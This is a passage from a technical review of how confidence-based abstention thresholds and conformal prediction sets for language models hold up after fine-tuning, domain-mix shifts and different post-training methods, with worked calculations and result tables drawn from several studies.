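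A programming problem can have many correct solutions, and Shihab and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. The model writes 32 programs for each problem, and they count the problem as covered if at least one of the programs they keep passes the tests. By this surrogate measure, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell 25 points with a stale threshold and 2 points with calibration replay. They say they keep a fixed share of the 32 programs, those with the lowest uncertainty. That rule uses no threshold, so it is unclear from their description how recalibration could have made a difference. They also say that the coverage theorem does not apply here.

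Several of the paper's references list the wrong authors. The reference list credits the survey by Campos and colleagues to Deutschmann and others, and the paper by Lin and colleagues to Auer and others. It also gets most of Zheng's co-authors wrong and credits a survey by Shi and colleagues to Wu and colleagues, an error confirmed by the reference list of *CurLL* (2025). Wrong references do not invalidate an experiment, but together with the inconsistent tables they suggest that the paper was not checked carefully.

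The direction of the result doesn't depend on these details. The rank argument predicts that an old threshold can fail after an update, and that resetting it with fresh scores from the same kind of question fixes the problem. The size of the loss may depend on the details, so the figures of 31 points and 3.4 times need to be replicated with models that are good at their tasks.

### From coverage to selective risk

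Shihab and colleagues measured prediction sets, not selective risk, but they suggest that systems that abstain based on confidence have the same problem. A loss of coverage shows that the scores have moved, but not whether the system now makes more or fewer errors.

Coverage can fall just as far whether the model has become less or more confident, but selective risk usually falls in the first case and rises in the second. An operator can tell which change occurred by comparing the participation rate before and after the update.

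Restoring coverage does not restore a limit on selective risk either. Suppose a system answers only when its prediction set contains a single label. On 100 questions with three possible labels each, 60 sets contain one label and the other 40 contain all three. The full sets always include the correct label, so if coverage is exactly at its 90 percent target, all ten misses are among the 60 answered questions. The selective risk is then 10/60, or 16.7 percent.

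The buffers are still useful. For multiple-choice tasks, the operator can run the stored questions through the new model, check whether its preferred answers match the stored labels, and calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate among answers that pass the confidence threshold. If 100 of the 200 pass, a 10 percent error limit at 95 percent confidence allows at most four errors among them. A model near chance on MNLI would make far more than four, so the operator could not certify any threshold and the system would have to abstain on that task.

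Each task needs more examples when the limit must hold for several tasks at once. To have 95 percent confidence that eight tasks all meet the limit, the operator can divide δ by eight, just as for eight candidate thresholds. Each task then needs at least 49 accepted answers without an error, even if its threshold was fixed in advance. A system that answers one question in five gets only about 40 accepted answers from a buffer of 200, too few to pass even if all of them were right. It would need about 245 labelled questions for each task.

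## Fine-tuning on one domain after another when the mix of questions is unknown

Calibration replay requires each question to be labelled by task, but users of a general assistant don't label their questions, and the mix of subjects changes over time. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (2026; preprint October 2025), Zhou and Cheng studied this problem in models fine-tuned on one subject domain after another. Their method uses one threshold for all questions and adjusts it to the estimated mix of domains.

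### Why one threshold fails

Zhou and Cheng build prediction sets for free-form questions. The model answers each question many times, and a text-similarity measure groups matching answers into clusters. In the basic version, a cluster's uncertainty score is one minus its share of the samples. If 14 of 20 samples are "Canberra", that cluster scores 0.30. The prediction set contains every cluster that scores below the threshold.

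For Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the quantiles of these scores differed across five domains of trivia questions. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 admits the correct answer for 98 percent of geography questions but 82 percent of entertainment questions. A developer who calibrates on equal numbers of both measures 90 percent coverage. If 80 percent of users' questions are about entertainment, coverage is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 82 = 85.2 percent. If 80 percent are about geography, coverage is 94.8 percent, and the sets are larger than they need to be.

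### Estimating the mix

After each round of fine-tuning, Zhou and Cheng store a buffer of 2,000 labelled questions from the new domain. They use half to locate the domain and half for calibration. An encoder network turns each question in the first half into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the average of these embeddings is the domain's centroid. They assign each incoming question to the domain whose centroid is closest in direction to the question's embedding.

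Some questions land in the wrong domain, but the developer can measure how often, because the domains of the calibration questions are known. Suppose 90 percent of geography questions land in geography and 10 percent in entertainment, while 20 percent of entertainment questions land in geography and 80 percent in entertainment. These four shares form a confusion matrix. Now 1,000 unlabelled questions arrive, and 340 land in geography. If g of the 1,000 are really about geography, then

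0.9g + 0.2(1,000 − g) = 340

which gives g = 200. The raw count overstated geography by 140 questions, because 160 entertainment questions landed there and only 20 geography questions went the other way. With K domains there are K such equations, and the developer solves them together by inverting the matrix.

Zhou and Cheng then adjust the calibration data to match the estimated mix. They either resample it, so that 20 percent of the examples are about geography, or keep every example and change its weight. They expect reweighting to be more stable when a domain is rare, since resampling may draw too few examples from it.

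### Weighted conformal prediction

The reweighting comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. In ordinary split conformal prediction with n calibration examples, each score has weight 1/(n + 1). The remaining 1/(n + 1) belongs to the new question, whose score is unknown, so the method places it at infinity. The weighted version gives example i the weight

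w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new))

where w(x) is the probability of question x in the new mix divided by its probability in the calibration mix. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 percent.

With 1,000 calibration examples per domain, each geography score gets a weight of about 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002 and each entertainment score about 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 admits 99 percent of the correct geography answers and 88 percent of the correct entertainment answers. The weighted total is 90.2 percent, so 0.7 is high enough to reach the 90 percent target, even though coverage on entertainment alone is below it.

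Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. When they drew test cases from a deliberately skewed mix, coverage without weights fell to 82.2 percent against a target of 90. With the true weights it rose to 90.8 percent, but it varied more between trials, since unequal weights shrink the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

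In the example above, the 2,000 calibration scores have an effective sample size of about 1,470. In Zhou and Cheng's most uneven trivia tests, the effective sample size of the 5,000 scores would be roughly 1,600 to 2,500, which is still plenty.

Estimated weights usually weaken the guarantee, but estimating a few domain proportions is much easier than estimating a separate ratio for every possible question. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) proves that when only the proportions of known groups change, coverage falls short by at most the largest value of q/n across groups, where q is a group's share of the new questions and n is its number of calibration examples. In the example, the limit is 0.8/1,000, or 0.08 percentage points. Estimating the shares from m new questions with known groups adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the shortfall, about 0.1 points for 1,000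 questions. Zhou and Cheng infer the groups instead of observing them, so their estimate has an additional error that this bound doesn't cover.

*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) adapts the proof to groups of answers and removes the shortfall by subtracting the same largest weight from the tolerated error. In the example, the developer would calibrate for 9.92 percent error instead of 10. Zhou and Cheng's formula has no such correction and leaves out the weight at infinity. It also doesn't divide by the number of calibration examples in the domain, which is harmless only because all their buffers are the same size.

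### What the weights cannot repair

Weighting the calibration data corrects for a change in the mix of questions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that this correction requires the distribution of correct answers to a given question to stay the same and the weights to be accurate. Both conditions can hold after fine-tuning and the guarantee can still fail, because fine-tuning changes the score function.

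Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model again, and the threshold of 0.7 now admits only 70 percent of the correct entertainment answers. The mix is still 20 to 80, so the weights do not change, and the stored scores still give a threshold of 0.7. Actual coverage is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 70 = 75.8 percent. Estimating the mix cannot reveal the problem, because the incoming questions contain no sign of it.

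The stored questions therefore need rescoring before they are weighted, and Zhou and Cheng list this extra computation as a limitation. With five domains and a recalibration after each one, the model answers 1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 15,000 calibration questions, each of them many times. The centroids and confusion matrix can be reused because the encoder is separate from the model being fine-tuned. Zhou and Cheng use the same domain estimates for all three models they test.

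### Refusing questions the model cannot answer

A threshold can only accept or reject answers the model has produced, so if the samples include a correct answer for only 80 percent of questions, plain sampling cannot exceed 80 percent coverage. Zhou and Cheng call those questions answerable. For the rest, they count "can't answer" as the correct response when calculating errors.

They detect unanswerable questions by normalised entropy, a measure of how much the samples disagree:

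NE = −(Σ f log f) / log M

where f is the share of samples in each cluster and M is the number of samples. It is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when all differ. Twenty samples split evenly between two answers give 0.23. In the preprint, Zhou and Cheng (2025) divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters instead, so an even split between two answers scored 1, as high as twenty different answers.

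Questions with low entropy get an ordinary prediction set. In a doubtful middle range the system adds "can't answer" to the set, and above that it refuses. Two error rates fix the boundaries: α₀ is the share of unanswerable questions that miss the label, and α₁ is the share of answerable questions that the system wrongly refuses. An answerable question also fails if the system accepts it but leaves the correct answer out, which happens at rate α. If r is the answerable share, the total error is

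α = (1 − r)α₀ + r(α₁ + α − αα₁)

and solving for the refusals gives

α₁ = (1 − r)(α − α₀) / (r(1 − α))

With α = 0.10, α₀ = 0.05 and r = 0.80, the system is allowed to wrongly refuse up to 1.4 percent of answerable questions. Forgetting lowers r, because the model no longer produces some answers it gave before. At r = 0.60, the limit rises to 3.7 percent.

An old value of r can make the thresholds too strict or too loose. If r falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and both error rates stay where they were, total error is 8.75 percent, which is under the 10 percent limit but stricter than necessary. If r instead rises from 0.60 to 0.80, perhaps because new training taught the model more answers, total error reaches 11.7 percent and exceeds the limit. Zhou and Cheng therefore measure r on the current calibration answers and choose the pair of error rates that gives the smallest average set. They use the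 same data to set the thresholds, which should make the result look slightly better than it is.

The published formulas appear to contain two slips. As printed, the rule makes the model refuse questions with low entropy, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Swapping the rule's two probabilities would fix this. The formulas also give a calibration question with no correct sample a score of 0, the best possible, when it should get the worst. This second slip would lower the threshold of the plain sampling baseline. If the code contains it too, it may partly explain why that baseline missed its target in most tests.

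### Results

Zhou and Cheng fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on three question sets. They divided TriviaQA into five domains, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) into three, and MMLU into four. Each domain had 10,000 training questions. In the uneven tests, one domain supplied 3,000 questions and each of the others supplied 200 to 500. In the balanced tests, each domain supplied 800 to 1,500. Coverage targets ranged from 75 to 95 percent. The results are averages of five runs.

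They present achieved coverage only as curves, without numerical values. On TriviaQA, calibration without balancing gave too much coverage when geography dominated and too little when entertainment dominated. Both reweighting and resampling brought coverage close to the target. They attribute the relative ease of the geography questions to geography being the last domain in the training sequence.

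The table shows the average set size on TriviaQA at a 90 percent target, after reweighting. It compares refusal based on entropy with refusal based on a small classifier trained to predict whether the model can answer.

| Model | Mix of questions | Entropy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 3.38 | 3.60 |
| | Mostly entertainment | 3.72 | 4.51 |
| | Mostly geography | 2.54 | 2.59 |
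| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| | Mostly entertainment | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| | Mostly geography | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Gemma-7B | Balanced | 6.36 | 8.97 |
| | Mostly entertainment | 11.11 | 12.91 |
| | Mostly geography | 2.72 | 3.42 |

Entropy gives smaller sets in every row, but a set of eleven answers is hardly useful. Raising the coverage target also makes the sets larger. For Llama with mostly entertainment questions, going from 90 to 95 percent coverage increases the average set from 3.72 to 10.49 answers.

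Set size only partly measures how well the refusal rule works. In Zhou and Cheng's analysis, a refused question adds nothing to the average set size, so a system can lower that average by refusing more often. They report neither participation nor selective risk, so an operator who needs a single answer can't tell from these results how often that answer would be wrong.

On HotpotQA, entropy's advantage is less consistent. With Llama and a 95 percent target, the classifier gave smaller sets than entropy in two of the three mixes, although the main text describes entropy as consistently better. The HotpotQA tables for Gemma and Mistral also match in 29 of their 30 entries. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one table is probably a copy of the other, in which case one model's results would be missing.

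### Three assumptions about the domains

The correction of the counts was in use before it was applied to language models. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) used it to estimate how common each class is in new data, for example how many patients have pneumonia during an outbreak. The method requires that examples within a class keep the same distribution, that the original data contain every class, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. The same three conditions apply when the classes are domains.

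The hardest condition to check is that the distribution of questions within each domain stays the same. If entertainment questions shift from old films to this month's releases, they may land in different clusters, and the model may answer fewer of them correctly. Both the estimated mix and the stored scores would then be wrong for that domain, even after rescoring. Zhou and Cheng assume that calibration and test questions from one domain come from the same distribution, and they draw both from the same dataset in their experiments.

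Separable clusters matter because overlap magnifies sampling noise. In the two-domain example, we divide by 0.7, the difference between the two rates (0.9 and 0.2), so a standard error of 1.5 points in the observed share (34 percent of 1,000 questions) becomes 2.1 points in the corrected share. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 16 points, which would make it nearly useless as an estimate.

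Zhou and Cheng's estimates were accurate enough to be useful. On TriviaQA, the estimated number of questions in a domain was off by 1 to 11 percent. On HotpotQA, where the domains overlap more, the error reached 24 percent, but only for a minor domain. For a domain with 350 questions out of 3,700, that is 84 questions. If coverage differed by 16 points between domains, as in the example above, an error of that size would shift total coverage by less than half a point. But real traffic may be harder to sort. Zhou and Cheng defined the TriviaQA and HotpotQA domains by keywords such as "river" and "actor", which probably makes them easier to tell apart.

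The third condition fails when users ask about a subject that no buffer contains. The method assigns every question to its nearest centroid, so it would treat medical questions as a combination of geography, history and the other known domains, and coverage on them could be anything. Bhattacharyya and Barber handle groups without calibration data by treating their scores as infinite. If such a group makes up 15 percent of questions and the coverage target is 90 percent, the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every candidate answer. This keeps the guarantee but makes the set useless, and it works only if the operator knows that the new group exists. Zhou and Cheng did not test an unseen domain. Estimating the mix also requires a batch of questions, so a live system would have to keep using its previous estimate until enough new questions had arrived.

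### Other methods for an unknown mix

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a batch of questions by training a classifier to estimate the probability that a question belongs to each domain. It uses those probabilities to set a separate threshold for each question. A second version averages the probabilities over a test set. The tests used photographs from 26 domains and a coverage target of 90 percent. Over 100 different mixes of the domains, ordinary calibration of one image model averaged 90.5 percent coverage, but with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The per-question version reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points, and the averaged version reduced it to 0.6.

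The averaged version skips inverting a confusion matrix and assumes that the classifier's average prediction is right for every possible mix, including one with a single domain. If the domains do not overlap, this requires a nearly perfect classifier.

A third version needs no domain labels. It keeps the calibration examples whose embeddings are most similar to the new question's and weights them by similarity. Lin and colleagues also use embeddings, but they weight each example by an estimate of how much more common its region of the embedding space is among the new questions than among the calibration examples. When embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, a large shift can give a few examples nearly all the weight, so Lin and colleagues damp the extreme ratios.

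Wang and colleagues tested the similarity version on Llama-3-8B with mixtures of TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They set the threshold to flag a chosen share of the model's wrong answers. Across 100 mixtures, the share flagged stayed closer to the target than with ordinary calibration. They did not change the model's weights during the test, so the stored scores were still up to date.

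## Different kinds of post-training applied to the same model

An operator can rescore with the new model, but a threshold on the new scores is useful only if they still rank right answers above wrong ones. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver, can change this ranking as well as the scale of the scores.

Early reports mostly suggested that post-training changes the scale of a model's confidence. Kadavath and co-authors found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers tuned a single temperature, as Moon recounts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that confidence matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. If tuning one temperature repairs the probabilities, the order of the answers by confidence has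 barely changed, so a new threshold will also work, as it did for the doubled logits.

### One model trained in three ways

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) also found changes in the order. They started each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, and used the same mathematics problems, so the finished models differ mainly because of the training method.

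In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote the solutions, and Li and colleagues kept only those with a correct final answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight attempts at each problem, with no solution to copy. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75, so a right attempt is 0.25 above it and a wrong one 0.75 below. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average ones less likely.

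In on-policy distillation, the smaller model writes its own solution, and the larger model computes the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training moves the smaller model's probabilities towards the larger model's.

The confidence score measures how concentrated the model's prediction of the next token is. It is the negative average logprob of the 20 most likely tokens:

c = −(1/20) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₂₀)

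This score rises as the model becomes more certain, even though it looks like an uncertainty score. With two tokens instead of 20, an even probability split gives 0.69, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 2.31 because the logarithm of the unlikely token's probability is very negative.

Li and colleagues computed c for the first token of the reply, before any reasoning. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and counted it as solved if the most common final answer was right. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the probability that a solved problem had a higher c than an unsolved one.

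| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.464 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.644 |

The averages give every benchmark the same weight, although AIME, an American mathematics contest, has only 30 problems a year. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved about nine of the 30 from 2024. With that split, a random score's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so most of the differences in the AIME columns could be due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, but each run only sampled new reasoning on the same problems.

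The result is much firmer on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The same model solved about 416 and failed on 84, so the AUROC of a pure-noise score would have a standard deviation of about 0.035. The model's AUROC of 0.255 is seven standard deviations below chance.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak opening score to the reward, which depends only on the final outcome. The choice of score probably matters too. The first token of a solution usually starts a stock phrase, and a model's certainty about that token may have little to do with whether the model can solve the problem. Neither point explains why the order reversed instead of becoming random.

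### Confidence along the reasoning

The ranking also depends on when the system reads the score. Li and colleagues tracked the average confidence of right and wrong solutions from the first token to the last. After supervised fine-tuning, right solutions had somewhat higher confidence for most of their length. After reinforcement learning, the two groups had almost the same confidence at the start but diverged quickly once the model had settled on an approach. After on-policy distillation, right solutions began with higher confidence, but wrong ones had higher confidence later.

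To test whether the confidence of finished solutions was useful, Li and colleagues kept the 10 percent of solutions with the highest average confidence for each problem and let only those vote on the answer. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning from 83.2 to 86.7 percent. It lowered the accuracy of the model trained by supervised fine-tuning from 85.2 to 83.0 percent and that of the distilled model from 89.0 to 85.8 percent.

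They then averaged confidence over only the part of the solution where it had been reliable on AIME 2024. For reinforcement learning, this was the last 40 percent, and MATH500 accuracy rose slightly further, to 87.2 percent. For distillation, it was the first 60 percent, and accuracy returned to 88.6 percent, no better than an ordinary vote.

These votes are among solutions to one problem, but an abstention threshold applies across different problems, so better voting does not guarantee a good threshold. Still, the results suggest that after reinforcement learning, an operator should try a different score before giving up on abstention. The drawback is that the system must finish its reasoning before it can decline to answer.

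### What a new threshold can restore

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 calibration questions correctly, and the operator wants 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of its answers will be wrong when it doesn't abstain. The table shows where the 80 wrong answers fall under two scores.

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers, score ranks well | Wrong answers, score ranks at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
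| High | 80 | 3 | 32 |
| Middle | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| Low | 60 | 47 | 24 |

The first score has an AUROC of about 0.86. The operator starts with the strictest of these thresholds, which admits only the high group. This group has 80 answers with three errors, and the Clopper-Pearson bound requires at least 76 accepted answers for three errors, so the threshold passes. Including the middle group would add 30 errors, so the operator keeps the strictest threshold, and the system answers 40 percent of questions.

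With the second score, 40 percent of the answers in every group are wrong. A stricter threshold reduces the number of answers but not the share of errors. The smallest sample that could pass is 29 answers without a mistake, and the chance of getting 29 right answers in a row is 0.6²⁹, or less than one in two million, so the system has to abstain on everything.

A score below chance does even worse, since a stricter threshold keeps mostly wrong answers. Such a score still contains information, because reversing it makes it better than chance. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, reversing the opening score would raise its AUROC on MATH500 from 0.255 to 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. An operator can discover this by grading the new model's answers, but not by reusing the old scores. Trying both directions doubles the number of thresholds tested, so the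 operator would need to halve δ.

### Fine-tuning that improved the ranking

Supervised fine-tuning gave a very different result in *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026). The Amazon researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights, on seven question-answering and classification tasks.

For classification, their confidence score is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For open answers, they ask the model "Is this answer correct?" and compute

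confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They compared supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. Each method used the same underlying training data and 1,600 training steps. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.806 | 0.163 |
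| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". DPO did worsen the confidence ranking, but GRPO left the AUROC unchanged and slightly reduced the calibration error.

The training data may explain much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Xie and colleagues included right and wrong answers, each paired with the correct "Yes" or "No", so fine-tuning directly trained the number they later used as the score. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on correct solutions, which contain no examples of the model being wrong. They also took their score before the reasoning, while Xie and colleagues took theirs from a chosen label or a finished answer.

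The reinforcement learning run also included the "Yes" or "No" questions, so the data cannot explain why it didn't improve the ranking. The loss function can explain at least part of the result. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 70 percent of the time. A model that replies "Yes" with probability q earns an average reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is

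−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true rate. Answers that are right 70 percent and 95 percent of the time therefore get different scores after ideal supervised fine-tuning, but after enough reinforcement learning both can end up near 1. According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had already been through GRPO before they began, which may be why more of it changed so little.

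One proposed repair is a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The model should train on its own correct solutions, because training on the original answers to a set of school mathematics problems cut its accuracy from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, while training on its own solutions raised accuracy to 94.6 percent. This repair changes the weights again, so it also makes the existing threshold out of date.

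#### The same threshold after each kind of training

Xie and colleagues divided each task's questions into ten equal groups by confidence and reported the accuracy of each group. Their TriviaQA figures show roughly how an abstention system would behave. The table compares a fixed threshold of 0.7 with the best threshold for a 10 percent error limit. The comparison is to the nearest group and includes no margin for sampling error.

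| Version of Qwen3-4B | AUROC | Answered at 0.7 | Wrong among those | Most it can answer with at most 10 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.829 | 70 percent | 31 percent | 20 percent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.908 | 40 percent | 9 percent | 40 percent |
| GRPO | 0.869 | 50 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| DPO | 0.851 | 50 percent | 17 percent | None |

All four versions answer between 52 and 55 percent of the questions correctly, but their error rates at a threshold of 0.7 range from 9 to 31 percent. An operator who switched from the supervised version to the GRPO version without changing the threshold would see participation rise by ten points and the error rate rise from 9 to 15 percent.

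The DPO version has a higher AUROC than the original model, but none of these cut-offs brings its error rate under the limit, because even among its most confident tenth of answers, 11.5 percent are wrong. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, whereas meeting a strict error limit depends on the few most confident answers. An operator comparing two versions should therefore also look at the error rate among those answers.

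A threshold kept after fine-tuning can also become stricter or looser depending on where it was set. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever its confidence is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the original model triggered a search on 25.0 percent of the questions and the version with supervised fine-tuning on only 1.6 percent. At 0.7, the shares were 29.0 and 57.6 percent. Moving the threshold hardly affected the original model because it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 0 or 1, whereas fine-tuning spread the scores out.

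### Better calibration with a worse ranking

A model can have no calibration error and still be unable to rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. If it is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.60, its confidence is accurate on average, but its AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, warns that methods that improve only calibration or only ranking can make the other worse.

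*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning on the confidence a model states in words reduced calibration error but also lowered AUROC. Adding a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning gave better results on both measures and preserved accuracy. A developer who published only the standard run's calibration error would report an improvement, even though the answers had become harder to filter by confidence.

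Preference training can have nearly the opposite effect. Moon compared the supervised and preference-trained stages of four open model families on multiple-choice questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, the change in AUROC was between −0.016 and +0.007. Kadavath and co-authors had described this kind of change in scale.

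The best confidence score may change with training. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026), in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, measured 12 confidence scores on six models and three datasets before and after supervised fine-tuning. Calibration sometimes changed considerably after one pass through the training data. In one case, a score based on the ratio between candidate outputs did well in the first passes, and one based on sums did better later. An operator can therefore use the stored questions to help choose a new score as well as a new threshold, provided that separate questions are available to certify the result.

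### A spoken "I don't know" is not a threshold

A model can also decline on its own, by writing that it doesn't know. Adam Kalai and co-authors propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t points. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t.

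Moon tested whether models follow such a rule, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt's wording affected how often they abstained far more than t did. With t at 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average, and adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

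Moon compared this with a threshold applied outside the model. The model answers every question, then judges in a fresh conversation whether its answer is true. Software calibrates the probability of "true" using labelled questions and withholds the answer unless the result is above t.

| Stated t | "I abstain" line: answered | Correct among those | External threshold: answered | Correct among those |
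|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 percent | 82 percent | 46 percent | 71 percent |
| 0.75 | 9 percent | 84 percent | 17 percent | 82 percent |
| 0.9 | 8 percent | 81 percent | 4 percent | 89 percent |

Participation under the external threshold cannot rise as t increases, because software makes the comparison. This does not guarantee anything about errors. The calibration labels also came from the same questions as the test. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number of questions, so the external threshold's main advantage at t = 0.5 was that it answered far more of them.

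Training did not reliably teach a model to apply the threshold itself. Moon fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on abstention decisions for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The fine-tuned model answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but a short instruction to keep replies brief made it answer 93 percent again at 0.75.

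After an update, an operator can recalibrate an external threshold but has no equivalent number to adjust for how often the model itself writes "I don't know". If the new version writes it more often, fewer answers reach the external threshold. The operator should record the "I don't know" replies as abstentions in the calibration file, because marking them wrong would make the model's answers look less reliable than they are.

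### Error and abstention rates from one version to the next

Moon's results let us compare an early and a final version of each model, with the rule stated at t = 0.75 and no "I abstain" line. Moon reports the abstention rate and an average score, with 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Subtracting the score from the share of questions answered, then dividing by four, gives the share of wrong answers. The last column is the AUROC of the model's judgement of its own answers.

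| Model | Version | Abstained | Wrong among answered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Final release | 70 percent | 45 percent | 0.81 |
| | After supervised fine-tuning | 48 percent | 63 percent | 0.74 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Final release | 5 percent | 38 percent | 0.75 |
| | After supervised fine-tuning | 5 percent | 40 percent | 0.70 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Final release | 5 percent | 46 percent | 0.66 |
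| | After supervised fine-tuning | 3 percent | 49 percent | 0.70 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Final release | 10 percent | 49 percent | 0.83 |
| | After supervised fine-tuning | 7 percent | 54 percent | 0.82 |

A model that followed the rule with accurate estimates would be wrong on at most 25 percent of the questions it answered, and all of these models were wrong far more often. Later training reduced the error rate in all four families, but in OLMo 2 it also weakened the score that an external threshold would use. An operator who saw only the lower error rate would not know that the threshold had become less effective.

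For commercial models, the share of correct answers alone can hide a similar change. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview without web search on 100Q-Hard, its internal set of difficult factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card, lists 60.1 percent of answers as correct and 12.9 percent as unsure. The remaining 27.0 percent were wrong, which is 31 percent of the questions the model tried to answer.

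The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 percent of the questions right. If it was unsure as often as Mythos Preview, it was wrong on 53 percent of the questions it attempted. If it was unsure on 41 percent of all questions, its error rate on attempted questions was also 31 percent, and the newer model's advantage was answering more questions at the same error rate.

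## A new prompt, lower precision or a new question domain

A threshold can stop working even if the model isn't trained further, such as when an operator rewrites the instructions around each question, stores the weights with fewer digits, or opens the system to a new kind of question. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested all three changes on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, open models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

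Most of their tests use ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions with four options each. The uncertainty score is the negative logprob of the model's preferred option after the four options' probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In each trial, they split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half. From 100 candidate thresholds, they chose the most permissive one whose 95 percent Clopper-Pearson bound stayed within a 10 percent risk limit. The main results average 500 such trials.

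When nothing changed between the calibration and test halves, Qwen answered 84.9 percent of the test questions and got 7.0 percent of those wrong. Its error rate still exceeded 10 percent in 11 percent of trials, more than the 5 percent δ permits. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration half making the bound loose, but a loose bound would make violations rarer. The violations more likely occurred because they searched 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them, and because both halves came from one fixed pool, so a calibration half with unusually few errors left more errors in the test half.

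Their own method sets a threshold for each group of questions, such as easy, medium and hard ones, and divides δ among the groups so that all the limits hold at once. If an answer fails its group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of the broader group. For Qwen, this ended the violations but cut participation to 47.8 percent. A single threshold, set strictly enough that the model answered equally few questions, protected the groups about as well in five of six comparisons. The tests of a new prompt or precision seem to use one ordinary threshold, because their starting figures match or nearly match that threshold's results.

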